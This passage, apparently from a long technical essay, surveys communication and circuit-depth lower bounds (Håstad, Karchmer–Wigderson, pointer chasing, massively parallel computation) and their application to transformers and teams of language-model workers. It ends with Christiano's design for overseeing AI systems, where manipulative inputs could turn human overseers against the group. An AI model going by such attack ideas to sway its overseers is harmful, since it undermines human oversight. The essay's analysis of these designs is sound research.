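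Suppose we fix most of the input bits by flipping coins and leave the rest free. An AND gate with a hundred inputs will almost certainly receive a 0 and become constant, and an OR gate with a hundred inputs will almost certainly receive a 1 and become constant too. The gates that survive depend on only a few free bits. The switching lemma shows that an OR of small ANDs can then very probably be rewritten as an AND of small ORs. Those ANDs merge with the ANDs on the level above, so the circuit loses a level. After a few repetitions, only two levels remain, and each gate at the bottom reads few bits.

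Parity doesn't simplify in this way. The fixed bits determine only whether to reverse the answer, and the circuit must still compute the parity of the free bits. A two-level circuit for that needs bottom gates that read every free bit, which contradicts the previous paragraph. So the original circuit must have so many gates that the simplification fails at one of them.

Håstad's theorem limits teams whose managers can each read many reports but can combine them only in simple ways. If each manager can add up ten reports and say whether the total is odd, the team needs only the six levels that the fan-in bound requires.

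### A conversation that costs as much as a formula is deep

Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson found a way to turn depth into communication. Their theorem concerns formulas, which are trees of AND and OR gates with two inputs each, whose leaves are input bits or negated input bits. (Circuits may use a gate's output in several places, which saves gates but not levels.)

In a game defined by a yes-or-no function f, Alice receives a string x with f(x) = 1 and Bob receives a string y with f(y) = 0. The strings must differ somewhere, and Alice and Bob have to agree on a position i where x_i ≠ y_i. *Proofs, Circuits, and Communication* (2022) states that f has a formula of depth d exactly when Alice and Bob can solve this game with a protocol of depth d, meaning they exchange at most d bits.

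Alice and Bob can use a formula as a protocol. They start at the top gate, whose output is 1 on her string and 0 on his. If it is an AND gate, both of its inputs are 1 for Alice and at least one is 0 for Bob, so Bob sends one bit to name an input that is 0 for him. If it is an OR gate, Alice names an input that is 1 for her. They then move down to the named input, which is again 1 for her and 0 for him. When they reach a leaf, their strings differ in the bit named there.

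The other direction, from protocol to formula, replaces each point where Alice speaks with an OR gate and each point where Bob speaks with an AND gate. The input pairs that reach a given leaf form a rectangle, and in every pair Alice's bit at the position named by the leaf differs from Bob's. All of Alice's strings in the rectangle must then have the same bit at that position, so the leaf becomes the input variable for that position or its negation. *Multiparty Karchmer-Wigderson Games and Threshold Circuits* (2020) extends the game to more players, which corresponds to gates that check whether enough of their inputs are ones.

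For parity, Alice holds a string with an odd number of ones, Bob holds one with an even number, and they must find a position where the strings differ. Suppose Alice has 1011 and Bob has 1001. Each sends the parity of the first half of their string. Both parities are odd, so the second halves must differ in parity. They then exchange their third bits, 1 and 0, which differ, so they have found a position by exchanging four bits in total. For strings of length n, this search takes 2 log₂ n bits when n is a power of two, so parity has a formula of that depth.

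V. M. Khrapchenko's 1971 bound shows that nothing shorter works. One can prove the bound with the game by counting the pairs in which Alice's and Bob's strings differ at exactly one position.

1. There are 2^(n−1) odd strings, and flipping any one of the n bits gives an even string. So there are n · 2^(n−1) such pairs.
2. Suppose a protocol has L possible conversations. Each covers a rectangle of, say, r of Alice's strings and s of Bob's, and ends with one position i.
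3. In that rectangle, each string can belong to only one of these pairs, because its partner must be the same string with bit i flipped. The rectangle therefore contains at most √(r · s) of them.
4. The areas r · s of all the rectangles add up to 2^(n−1) · 2^(n−1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the L rectangles together contain at most √L · 2^(n−1) of the pairs.
5. Since they must contain all n · 2^(n−1), L is at least n².

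A conversation of d bits has at most 2^d outcomes, and the game for parity needs at least n², so d ≥ 2 log₂ n. The same count bounds formula size because, as *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2024) notes, a function's smallest formula has as many leaves as the smallest protocol for its game. A formula for the parity of a million bits therefore has at least a trillion leaves and 40 levels. Workers who can each compute the parity of two bits need only 20 levels.

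The Karchmer–Wigderson theorem is less useful when each worker can do more than a single gate. Any function of ten bits can be written as an OR of at most 1,024 ANDs, which is a formula of depth at most 14, so one worker who combines ten one-bit messages can replace up to 14 levels of gates. Dividing parity's 40 levels of gates by 14 shows only that a tree of such workers needs at least three levels, while the simple fan-in bound already gives six.

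Researchers still use the game to look for better bounds. *The General Adversary Bound* (2021) uses it to turn a measure from the study of quantum algorithms into a bound on formula size. *On Top-Down and Local Lower Bounds for AC^0 Circuits* (2026) conjectures a stronger form of the result that parity is outside AC⁰, but its best bounds for the corresponding communication game hold only for restricted protocols, such as those with linear messages.

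### When the question should come first

Tree depth is the number of levels that messages move up in one pass. If workers can also ask each other questions, the number of rounds and who speaks first matter too. The simplest example is the index problem, in which Alice holds a table of n bits, Bob holds a position, and they want to find the entry at that position. The contract with 40 defined terms was an instance of this problem.

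As with the contract, a single message from Alice needs n bits, one for each entry, if Bob must always answer correctly. If Bob speaks first, he names the position in log₂ n bits, rounded up, and Alice replies with one bit. For a table of a million entries, that is 21 bits instead of a million.

A single message must still be long even if Bob is allowed some errors. Suppose Alice's table is random and Bob must be right with probability at least 2/3, whichever entry he needs. Her message then has to carry at least 0.08 bits of information about each entry. Because the entries are independent, that adds up to at least about 82,000 bits for a million entries. If Bob may be wrong only a tenth of the time, the minimum rises to about 531,000 bits. Chu and Shen also use the index problem to test whether teams of language models benefit from asking first.

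The gap matters in a tree where workers only report upwards, because the worker who reads the table is always in Alice's position. HCH lets a person send a question down, so the exchange needs one extra step instead of a very long report.

### Following a chain of pointers

One question is not always enough, because the answer to it may determine what to ask next. In pointer chasing, Alice and Bob each hold a list of n entries, and each entry names a position in the other's list. They start at position 1 of Alice's list and want to know where they are after k steps. With eight entries each, the lists might be:

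| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's list | 5 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Bob's list | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

For a chain of four links, Alice looks up position 1 and sends 5. Bob looks up position 5 and sends 3. Alice looks up position 3 and sends 2. Bob looks up position 2 and announces the answer, 8. This takes four messages of three bits each. In general, k rounds of about log₂ n bits each are enough.

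If they have only three rounds, Alice must announce the answer in her second message. By then she knows that the last link is entry 2 in Bob's list, but she can't see that entry. Bob didn't know which entry she would need when he sent his only message, so it would have had to cover every possible one, which is the index problem again.

Papadimitriou and Sipser introduced pointer chasing for two links and found an exponential gap between one round and two. Nisan and Wigderson (1993) showed that for a chain of k links, any error-free protocol with only k − 1 rounds needs on the order of n − k log n bits. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, gives a one-page proof of a bound of n/8 bits, which does not shrink as the chain gets longer. With a million entries and ten links, Alice and Bob need 200 bits in ten rounds but about 125,000 or more in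 nine. To learn only whether the final position is odd or even, they need at most about a million bits, because whoever holds the last link can send one bit about every entry in advance.

Viola's proof uses round elimination, which removes the first message of a protocol and shows that the rest solves a shorter chain. Losing a round has much the same effect as letting the wrong person speak first. Suppose, then, that Bob speaks first although the chain starts in Alice's list, and that the whole conversation takes fewer than n/8 bits.

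1. Bob's first message is short, so the most common one is compatible with a large share of all the lists he might hold. Keep only those lists.
2. Some of Bob's entries may now be predictable, in the sense that one value is at least twice as likely as it would be by chance. Fix them one by one to their likeliest values. A short message can't make many entries predictable, so this affects at most a quarter of the list.
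3. Alice's first entry is still unpredictable, so at least half the time it leads to one of Bob's unpredictable entries. Fix it so that it does.
4. The chain now starts at that entry in Bob's list and is one link shorter. Alice speaks next, so the wrong person is again speaking first, with one round fewer.

Repeating these steps removes every message. One person must then name the first bit of an unpredictable entry in the other person's list without having heard anything about it, so they can't always be right.

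Randomness reduces the extra communication needed to save a round but doesn't eliminate it. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a protocol by Nisan and Wigderson that saves a round this way. Alice and Bob use shared coins to choose 10n/k positions and begin by sending each other their entries there. They then follow the chain as usual, and if it lands on a chosen position, the other person already knows the next entry, which saves a round. If each has a million entries (n) and the chain has 100 links (k), they send 100,000 entries each. Each step then has a one-in-ten chance of landing on a shared position, and the chance that all 100 steps miss is below one in 30,000. The exchange takes about four million bits, while following the chain in 100 rounds takes 2,000.

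Mao and colleagues proved that a protocol with k − 1 rounds needs at least on the order of n/k + k bits of communication, even if it may err a third of the time. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 bits in the example, so the number of bits actually needed could be far below four million.

For very long chains, being one round short makes little difference. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues proved in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) that a randomised protocol needs on the order of k log(n/k) bits to follow k links through a list of n entries, however many rounds it has. Once k passes √n, or 1,000 links for a list of a million entries, this bound is close to the number of bits Nisan and Wigderson's protocol needs with k − 1 rounds. For some chain lengths above √n, the result also refutes a conjecture by Mao and colleagues that the protocol's extra factor of log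 n is unnecessary.

These theorems concern the total communication between two people, but a large team can spread that communication over many short messages sent at the same time. Suppose a million workers each hold one entry that points to a worker, and no two entries point to the same one. Each worker asks the worker its entry points to where that worker's entry leads, and so learns where a chain starting from its own entry leads after two steps. Each then puts the same question to the worker two steps along, which gives the position after four steps, and the next repetition gives it after eight. Following a chain of 1,024 links takes ten such exchanges, with no message longer than about 20 bits. The workers send about 20 million messages in total and save about a thousand rounds.

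### Massively parallel computation

Large data centres work much like a tree of bounded workers. Systems such as MapReduce spread the data over many machines, none of which can hold all of it. In each round, every machine computes on what it has, can send messages to any other machine, and waits for the next round. Karloff, Suri and Vassilvitskii proposed the first theoretical model of such systems, according to *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020).

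*Shuffles and Circuits* (Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang, 2017) removes almost every restriction from this model to prove lower bounds that apply as widely as possible. Each machine can receive at most s bits per round, where s is smaller than the input. There can be any number of machines, and each has unlimited ability and time and can send messages to any other. If we treat machines as workers and rounds as levels of the tree, this is the closest formal match to factored computation.

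The simple fan-in bound doesn't quite hold here, because workers can communicate by staying silent. Roughgarden and colleagues give an example with a fan-in of two bits, where the task is to determine whether three bits are not all equal. Three workers read bits 1 and 2, bits 2 and 3, and bits 3 and 1. Each sends a 1 to a fourth worker if it sees 0 followed by 1, and otherwise sends nothing. Going round the three bits in a circle, 0 is followed by 1 exactly once if the bits are not all equal, and never if they are. The fourth worker therefore receives at most one message, and can answer by whether one arrives. Applying the same method to three groups of three bits, and then to the three results, computes a function of nine bits in three rounds. A fixed tree with a fan-in of two would need four levels.

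To prove a bound that allows for silence, Roughgarden and colleagues represent the computation by polynomials in the input bits. For each worker and each thing it might receive, there is a polynomial that equals 1 on the inputs where the worker receives exactly that and 0 on all others. What a worker receives consists of at most s separate bits or silences, each of which depends on a worker in an earlier round. Multiplying the s polynomials for these events raises the degree by a factor of at most s. Silence costs nothing extra, because its polynomial is 1 minus the polynomials for receiving a 0 and receiving a 1. After r rounds, the degree is therefore at most s^r, and

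r ≥ log_s(degree of f),

where the degree of f is the lowest degree of any polynomial that matches f on all inputs.

Parity has the highest possible degree, n. If each bit x_i is 0 or 1, the product of all the factors (1 − 2x_i) is +1 when the string has an even number of 1s and −1 when it has an odd number, and multiplying it out gives a term that contains every variable. No polynomial of lower degree matches it on all inputs. Parity therefore needs at least log_s n rounds, and using silence as a signal doesn't lower this bound.

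Coin flips don't help either. A team that is right with probability 2/3 corresponds to a polynomial that stays within 1/3 of the right answer. Averaging it over all strings with the same number of ones gives a polynomial in that number alone. This polynomial must cross 1/2 at least n times between 0 and n, so its degree is again at least n.

With s = 1,000, computing the parity of a million bits takes at least two rounds. Deciding whether two given points in a network of a million points are connected takes at least four, because Roughgarden and colleagues show that this problem's degree equals the number of possible links, about 500 billion.

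A task that requires a lot of total communication doesn't necessarily require many rounds. Roughgarden and colleagues give the example of matrix multiplication, which requires total communication proportional to the size of the matrix but is easy for MapReduce because many machines send their share at once. A low degree doesn't guarantee few rounds either. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a function of four bits with degree three that no one-round computation with s = 3 can compute.

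With unlimited workers, log_s n rounds are also enough to compute any function. Each possible input gets its own tree of workers, which checks whether the actual input matches it. The tree that finds a match sends the answer. This takes 2ⁿ trees, which is more than 10³⁰ for a 100-bit input, and each input bit has to reach a worker in every tree. Any proof that a task needs more depth than this must therefore use the fact that real teams have fewer workers.

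### Why larger depth bounds are hard to prove

A natural requirement is that the number of workers grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Roughgarden and colleagues show that even under this requirement, proving a depth bound much above log_s n would settle a famous open question about circuits, which is whether the class P contains any problems beyond those in its subclass NC¹. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NC¹ contains those that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of levels proportional to log n and a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of n.

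In this argument, each worker computes a small piece of a circuit. A gate depends on at most two gates one level below it, four gates two levels below, and s gates log₂ s levels below. A worker who can read s bits can therefore compute the gate's output in one round from the results log₂ s levels below. If s is 1,024, each round covers ten levels. A circuit with 60 levels, about three times log₂ of a million, takes six rounds.

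Every problem in NC¹ therefore takes at most a fixed multiple of log_s n rounds. Proving that some problem in P needs more than any such multiple would show that P and NC¹ differ. The same argument applies to any model with this many workers in which each can read s bits per step and evaluate a small circuit on them. If s is √n, log_s n is two, so even a proof that some problem in P can't be solved in any fixed number of rounds would separate the classes.

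Researchers therefore rely on unproved conjectures for larger bounds. The best known concerns the problem of telling whether a network is one large ring or two rings of half the size. Workers can solve this problem by the doubling method above in a number of rounds proportional to log n, and the conjecture is that they can't do substantially better when each has room for only a small part of the network. Nanongkai and Scquizzato (2020), in *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations*, describe the conjecture as one of the standard assumptions in the field. For a million points, the method takes about 20 doublings, whereas the degree argument with s = 1,000 can't prove a lower bound above four rounds.

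Other bounds follow if the conjecture is true. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) describes one for problems that take D rounds when each point in a network can communicate only with its neighbours. Massively parallel algorithms of a certain natural type would need on the order of log D rounds to solve these problems. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* avoids the barrier in a different way, using ideas from cryptography.

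Roughgarden and colleagues called the question of whether NC¹ equals P notorious in 2017. AI systems have since proved lower bounds that people had failed to prove for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, lists a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. He now believes that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two mathematicians found another result in the matrix multiplication paper, which is that Boolean circuits for checking whether all items in a list are different need a number of gates that grows faster than the list. This result doesn't concern the number of levels, and none of the results on Aaronson's list separates NC¹ from P.

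The barrier applies only to workers who can evaluate any small circuit on the bits they read. For weaker workers, much stronger bounds are possible without settling the question, as Håstad's theorem shows for managers who can report only "all" or "any".

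## Lower bounds for workers that are language models

When the worker is a language model, the network's design determines how much information the model can move and how it can combine that information. Most current models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to each position from other positions, and a second step transforms the numbers at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so counting the information it carries gives communication bounds within a single model.

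### One layer of attention as a protocol

A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. To compute its output at position t, a head gives each position j a positive weight r_j, which depends only on the tokens at t and j and where they stand. It also computes a list of d numbers, v_j, from the token at j. The output is the weighted average

(r_1 · v_1 + r_2 · v_2 + …) / (r_1 + r_2 + …).

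Suppose Alice holds the first half of the text and Bob holds the second half, which ends with the token at t. If Alice knows that token, she can add up her share of the sum above the line, which gives d numbers, and her share of the sum below it, which gives one more. Bob adds his own shares, divides, and has the head's output. With H heads and p bits per number, Alice has sent

H · (d + 1) · p bits.

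A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit precision carries 66,048 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, from Alice to Bob, however long Alice's half of the input is.

### Why one layer cannot compose two functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies this count to questions that take two lookups. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. If g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

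Three people each hold part of the prompt. Grace has the facts about mothers, Faye has the facts about professions, and Xavier has the question. All three know that the question concerns John, but only Grace knows who his mother is. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message, but they can't talk to each other, because in a single layer the attention weights at the final position depend only on the final token and the token it is compared with.

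1. Let Grace send as much as she likes. The only thing Xavier needs from her is the name of John's mother.
2. Faye doesn't know that name, so her message can depend only on her own table.
3. If there are also n professions, Faye might hold any of nⁿ tables. With B bits she can send 2^B different messages. If B is less than n log₂ n, there are fewer messages than tables, so two different tables lead to the same message.
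4. Those two tables disagree about somebody's profession. If that person is John's mother, Xavier receives the same messages in both cases although the right answers differ, so he is wrong in one of them.
5. A layer that always answered correctly would give Faye a protocol with only H(d + 1)p bits. It must therefore satisfy H(d + 1)p ≥ n log₂ n.

For the example layer, this becomes impossible at about 5,300 people. Above that number, the layer must also be wrong fairly often. If Faye's table is random and her message is R bits too short, it is short by an average of R/n bits per entry, and Peng and colleagues show that Xavier errs with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n). With 10,000 people, this lower bound is about 17 per cent.

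This is the index problem again, because Faye has to speak before she knows which entry matters. Peng and colleagues point out that the facts about mothers hardly matter to the difficulty. A list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?" causes the same problem if the answer has to appear at the last token, because Einstein's name is at an earlier one. They also think the bound overestimates what a transformer can do. It allows Faye any code she can devise, whereas a real layer can send only weighted sums, which are an inefficient way to encode a table.

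A model can avoid the problem by writing down the mother's name before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. The name then becomes a token, so the next step needs only one lookup. Peng and colleagues used pointer chasing to show that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to follow a long enough chain of lookups. The constants make this bound weak in practice. The proof uses a chain of √(n/(Hdp))/100 lookups, which is barely more than one lookup for the example layer with a table of a billion entries.

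### Each further layer adds a round

Real models have many layers, and earlier limits on deep transformers depended on unproved conjectures. Chen, Peng and Wu proved the first unconditional bound for more than one layer in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They split the prompt into consecutive blocks and give each block to a player. Each layer is a round in which each player asks every player with an earlier block for information, and receives at most 2Hdp bits from each of them per token in its own block. The players who answer then forget the request, because in a model that generates text, the values computed at a position can't depend on later tokens.

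The hard task is a chain of L lookups whose tables appear in the wrong order. The prompt begins with the largest table, which the last lookup uses, and ends with part of the address for each lookup. Chen and colleagues show that a model with L layers can't solve this task if Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. The proof goes layer by layer, keeping a large family of possible early tables that have so far led to identical messages to all later blocks. Each layer shrinks the family, but after L layers it still contains two tables that differ in the entry needed to answer the question.

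One more layer makes the task easy, with a width that grows only as a power of log n. A single layer can solve it by writing out L steps. The theorem therefore proves that making up for missing depth can take a very large width, but it sets no limit on any model in use. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens.

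The bound from Chen and colleagues depends on information flowing only forwards. A comparable bound for transformers in which every token can draw on every other would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Lower bounds for massively parallel computation face a similar barrier. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) reuses their communication model to bound the width of transformers with a fixed number of layers. For one layer, the plain index problem is still enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses it to show that a layer that finds the next point in a network with M links must carry on the order of M bits.

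State-space models are the main alternative to transformers. They read tokens one at a time and keep a state of d numbers in each layer. Each token multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector. The matrix and vector depend on the token but not on the state. The combined effect of a block of tokens is therefore also one matrix and one vector, so a player can summarise a block of any length in (d² + d)p bits.

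Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, turn L layers into L rounds in which each player sends such a summary to everyone further along. They then give the odd-numbered blocks to Alice and the even-numbered ones to Bob, which makes the task a pointer-chasing problem with too few rounds. By the bound of Mao and colleagues, a model with L layers that follows a chain through L + 3 tables of N entries must satisfy

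d²p ≥ on the order of N/L³.

With L + 4 layers, a state of a single number with about log N bits is enough. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) had proved a bound of this type for one layer. The new bound is more useful than the transformer bound because it grows in proportion to the size of the table, but it is still useful only for large tables. For a million entries and ten layers, ignoring constants, a state of eight 16-bit numbers is enough to meet it.

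Zubić and colleagues also found that it matters when the model writes its reasoning. If it starts only after reading the whole input, the bound stays the same, because all further steps work from the same final state. If it may write one token after each token it reads, a single layer with about log N bits of state can follow a chain of any length, because writing the state out as a token lets the next update depend on it. This timing helps a transformer less, since it can still attend to the whole prompt after reading it.

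### Attention can search before it sends

If Alice may send only one message and no errors are allowed, index, disjointness and equality each need *n* bits. Inside a transformer, all three can take little communication. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) splits a prompt into a prefix and a suffix and allows two kinds of communication between them. The prefix side sends *a* bits, chosen without knowledge of the suffix. The suffix side also receives up to *b* tokens of the prefix, selected by a rule that may use the whole suffix but must be applied to each prefix token separately. Both sides have unlimited computing power.

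For disjointness, let the prefix be Alice's calendar and the suffix Bob's. The rule picks any hour when both are free. If it picks a token, their free hours overlap, and if it picks none, they don't. One bit and one token are enough for every cut, including cuts through the middle of a calendar. The count is this low because it includes only the tokens that cross the cut and leaves out the search, in which the rule compares Bob's calendar with every one of Alice's hours.

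Parity still needs only one bit and no tokens. Majority needs on the order of log n bits, even if the suffix side may also receive as many as n^0.9 tokens of the prefix. The communication needed to decide whether a path connects two points in a network grows as a power of the number of links. Whether a link matters depends on other links, so a rule applied to each token separately can't pick out the right ones.

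Results like these depend on how attention is idealised. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies a class of transformers with restricted information about position, for which Alice only needs to send about log N bits for Bob to compute everything in his half. These transformers therefore can't check whether two halves of a text are identical.

Schnabel and colleagues suspect that trained models can reliably carry only a small, fixed amount of information across a cut. In their tests, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on problems that need little communication and failed on fairly small cases of problems that need more. The result for majority is ambiguous evidence for this explanation. A count up to 1,000 takes only ten bits, so a failure at that length means either that the channel is remarkably narrow or that the model has some other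 weakness, such as poor counting, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed very well on the hard problems, using very many reasoning tokens. Both the performance and the token use agree with the theory. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with chain of thought, two bits and three tokens per step are enough for any problem a computer can solve, though the number of steps may be enormous. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the communication per step is fixed, majority needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to n.

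### A team of transformers with separate chunks

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, come closest to a theory of factored computation with language models. Each of w workers reads its own chunk of N/w tokens. At each step a worker can write a token of reasoning, send one token to another worker or to all of them, or receive one. A token carries on the order of log N bits. One worker serves as the manager and gives the answer. Four quantities describe the cost:

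- Width is the number of workers, w.
- Size is the total number of steps that all workers take.
- Depth is the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. It approximates the time the team needs. Unlike tree depth, it includes reasoning, so a worker who writes 100 tokens before reporting adds 100.
- The communication budget is the number of steps at which somebody sends a message.

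Size is at most w times depth, since no worker takes more steps than the longest chain. A single worker with a long enough context can simulate the whole team by carrying out each member's steps in turn. Its size is the same up to a constant factor, so a team never saves more than that in total work. A team can save time, by a factor of at most about w, and it lets each worker read less. The three tasks that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse differ in how much time a team saves and how many messages it needs.

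| Task | Depth | Messages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | proportional to w |
| State tracking | about N/w + log w | proportional to w | proportional to N |
| k-hop reasoning | proportional to k | proportional to k | at most proportional to w · k |

In recall, the input is a list of names with a value for each, and the workers have to find the value for one name. Each worker searches its own chunk with attention, which takes a constant number of steps. Only the worker that finds the name sends a message to the manager. With more workers, the list can be longer without requiring more time or messages.

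State tracking means finding the combined effect of a sequence of operations, such as swaps of balls between bins. When N operations are split evenly among w workers, each worker combines the operations in its chunk in about N/w steps. The workers then merge their results in pairs, up a tree with log₂ w levels. More workers finish sooner, but each must send a message because any chunk can change the result.

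In k-hop reasoning, the workers hold facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary" and have to answer a question that chains k relations, such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" The manager broadcasts the first lookup, the worker who holds the fact replies, and the manager broadcasts the next. To prove the lower bound, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider two workers who hold the relevant facts alternately. They use a known result that two such workers must exchange on the order of k bits to compose k permutations of five objects. Since a worker sends about log N bits per step, the depth must be at least roughly k/log(N + k), however many other workers there are.

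Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no task lets larger teams of workers finish faster while the number of messages stays constant. Suppose the number of messages is constant for every team size, including a team of N workers with one token each. Each of these workers has a bounded amount to process, so it finishes in a constant number of steps. Because a transformer computes at all its positions in parallel, a single one with a few extra layers can do the work of all N workers at once, then write out the few messages in a constant number of steps. One worker therefore needs only constant time, so adding workers cannot speed up the task by more than a constant factor.

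### Parity with reasoning and with votes

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an idealised transformer, in which each head takes information only from the position with the highest weight, needs on the order of N written steps to compute the parity of N bits. Because one worker can imitate a team, a team of w workers also needs a total size of at least the order of N, and a depth of at least the order of N/w. Up to constant factors, one worker needs 1,024 steps for 1,024 bits, 32 workers need 32 + 5 = 37, and 1,024 workers need 1 + 10 = 11.

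A common alternative is to give every worker the whole input and take the most frequent answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that if each worker may write only on the order of log N tokens, at least 2^(Ω(N^c)) workers are needed for the vote to always compute parity correctly, where Ω means "at least on the order of" and c is a positive constant that depends on the number of layers and heads. The proof converts each worker into a circuit of AND and OR gates, with a fixed number of levels, that checks every possible short chain of thought in parallel. The vote adds a single majority gate on top, and an older theorem shows that circuits of this kind must be huge to compute parity. The pairwise method takes about as long and needs only N workers.

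The comparison is fair for exact answers, but it leaves out two things. A voter who may write N tokens can compute parity alone. And real workers make mistakes, which votes can reduce and trees can spread. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate that if each of M workers in a parity tree independently errs with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2,

because it is wrong exactly when an odd number of workers err. A tree for 256 bits in which each worker combines four has 85 workers. If each of them is right 99 per cent of the time, the answer is wrong 41 per cent of the time.

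### Experiments with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the protocols mainly on two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. A program controlled which workers exchanged messages, and each worker's prompt specified its role and how to reason. The baseline was a vote among eight workers that each read the whole input. The researchers tried 2 to 16 voters and found no significant gain beyond eight.

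To test recall, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a collection of essays, which they repeated to make longer texts. Voters did worse as the text grew, while workers who each read a short chunk and reported to one manager kept the same accuracy and used a steady number of tokens. The advantage was smaller on lists of random keys and values. At 64 to 512 pairs, the methods performed similarly, and voting sometimes did better. The researchers suggest that workers whose chunk lacks the key may invent a value.

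The parity test compared a single manager, a tree and a vote on strings of 16 to 512 bits. With a single manager, each worker took eight bits and reported to the manager, who had to combine 64 reports for the longest strings. In the tree, no worker combined more than four reports. The tree was the most accurate throughout, especially on long strings, and the single manager did better than the vote. As the number of messages increased, the number of tokens written along the tree fell roughly as the theory predicts. With very many messages it rose slightly again, because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

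The k-hop reasoning experiments used 100, 200 or 500 generated facts about people and questions with 4 to 20 hops. Doing one lookup at a time, with 20 facts per worker, generally beat voting. Both its lead and the number of tokens along the longest chain grew with the number of hops. At four hops voting sometimes won, probably because each extra round adds a chance of failure and a short chain of facts is still easy to follow in one long list.

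The token counts are better evidence for the theory than the accuracy results, since the theorems predict resource use and assume workers that never make mistakes. The accuracy results show that short, simple jobs helped these particular models. The methods also used different amounts of computation. With 500 facts, 25 workers searched at every hop, while the vote used eight workers once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o3, which tend not to follow a prescribed method or show their reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether the tree would still help stronger workers.

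### What would change with better workers

Much of the computation needed for parity is due to the limits of the transformer. An unconstrained worker finds the parity of its chunk in a single step, however long the chunk is, so the N/w steps and the total size of order N are no longer needed. Every worker must still report, and the reports must still be merged in levels, because a worker that receives one token at a time can't take in w reports at once. Voting no longer requires a huge number of voters. Every voter sees the whole input, so no information needs to cross a cut, and one unconstrained voter is enough.

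Even for transformers, the bound of order N depends on how the model is idealised. It holds when each attention head reads one position, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues extend it to ordinary attention with fixed precision and width. But Chen and colleagues note that a transformer whose width grows as a power of log n can compute parity without any written reasoning.

Recall, by contrast, takes little computation because attention is good at searching. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues expect recall to be harder for teams of recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a fixed-size memory, but think such teams may track state more efficiently. A conventional computer would need time proportional to the length of its chunk for either task. A theory that leaves out what workers are good at would therefore miss the difference between the two tasks.

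The limits on composed lookups come partly from communication and partly from the model's design. Faye cannot compress a random table into fewer than n log₂ n bits, however intelligent she is. But she has to speak before hearing the mother's name only because the model has a single layer. If the model had another layer, or could write one word before answering, she could hear the name first.

The lower bound on messages for k-hop reasoning comes only from the need to communicate, so it holds for two workers of any ability. Fischer and colleagues likewise prove a lower bound on the communication needed for pointer chasing, with no limit on the number of rounds. Asking several questions at once, as in the doubling method for pointer chains, can save time when many workers hold the relevant facts. This doesn't help when only two workers hold all the facts, because the channel between the workers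 carries only one token per step.

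## The view that small messages suffice if workers can reread the input

The cut inequality applies only if no worker on Alice's side can read what Bob holds. Christiano's design for overseeing AI systems drops this condition. Any worker can read any part of the input, a little at a time, and workers can tell each other where to look instead of what they saw. A problem that needs a very long message under a fixed input partition may need only messages of a few words in this design.

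Christiano wants small messages for security. Some input, such as a clever argument or a threat, might turn a conscientious person against the group. He calls this an attack. Consulting ten copies of the person doesn't help, because the same input works on all ten. He therefore proposes breaking every query into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

### How simple the pieces have to be

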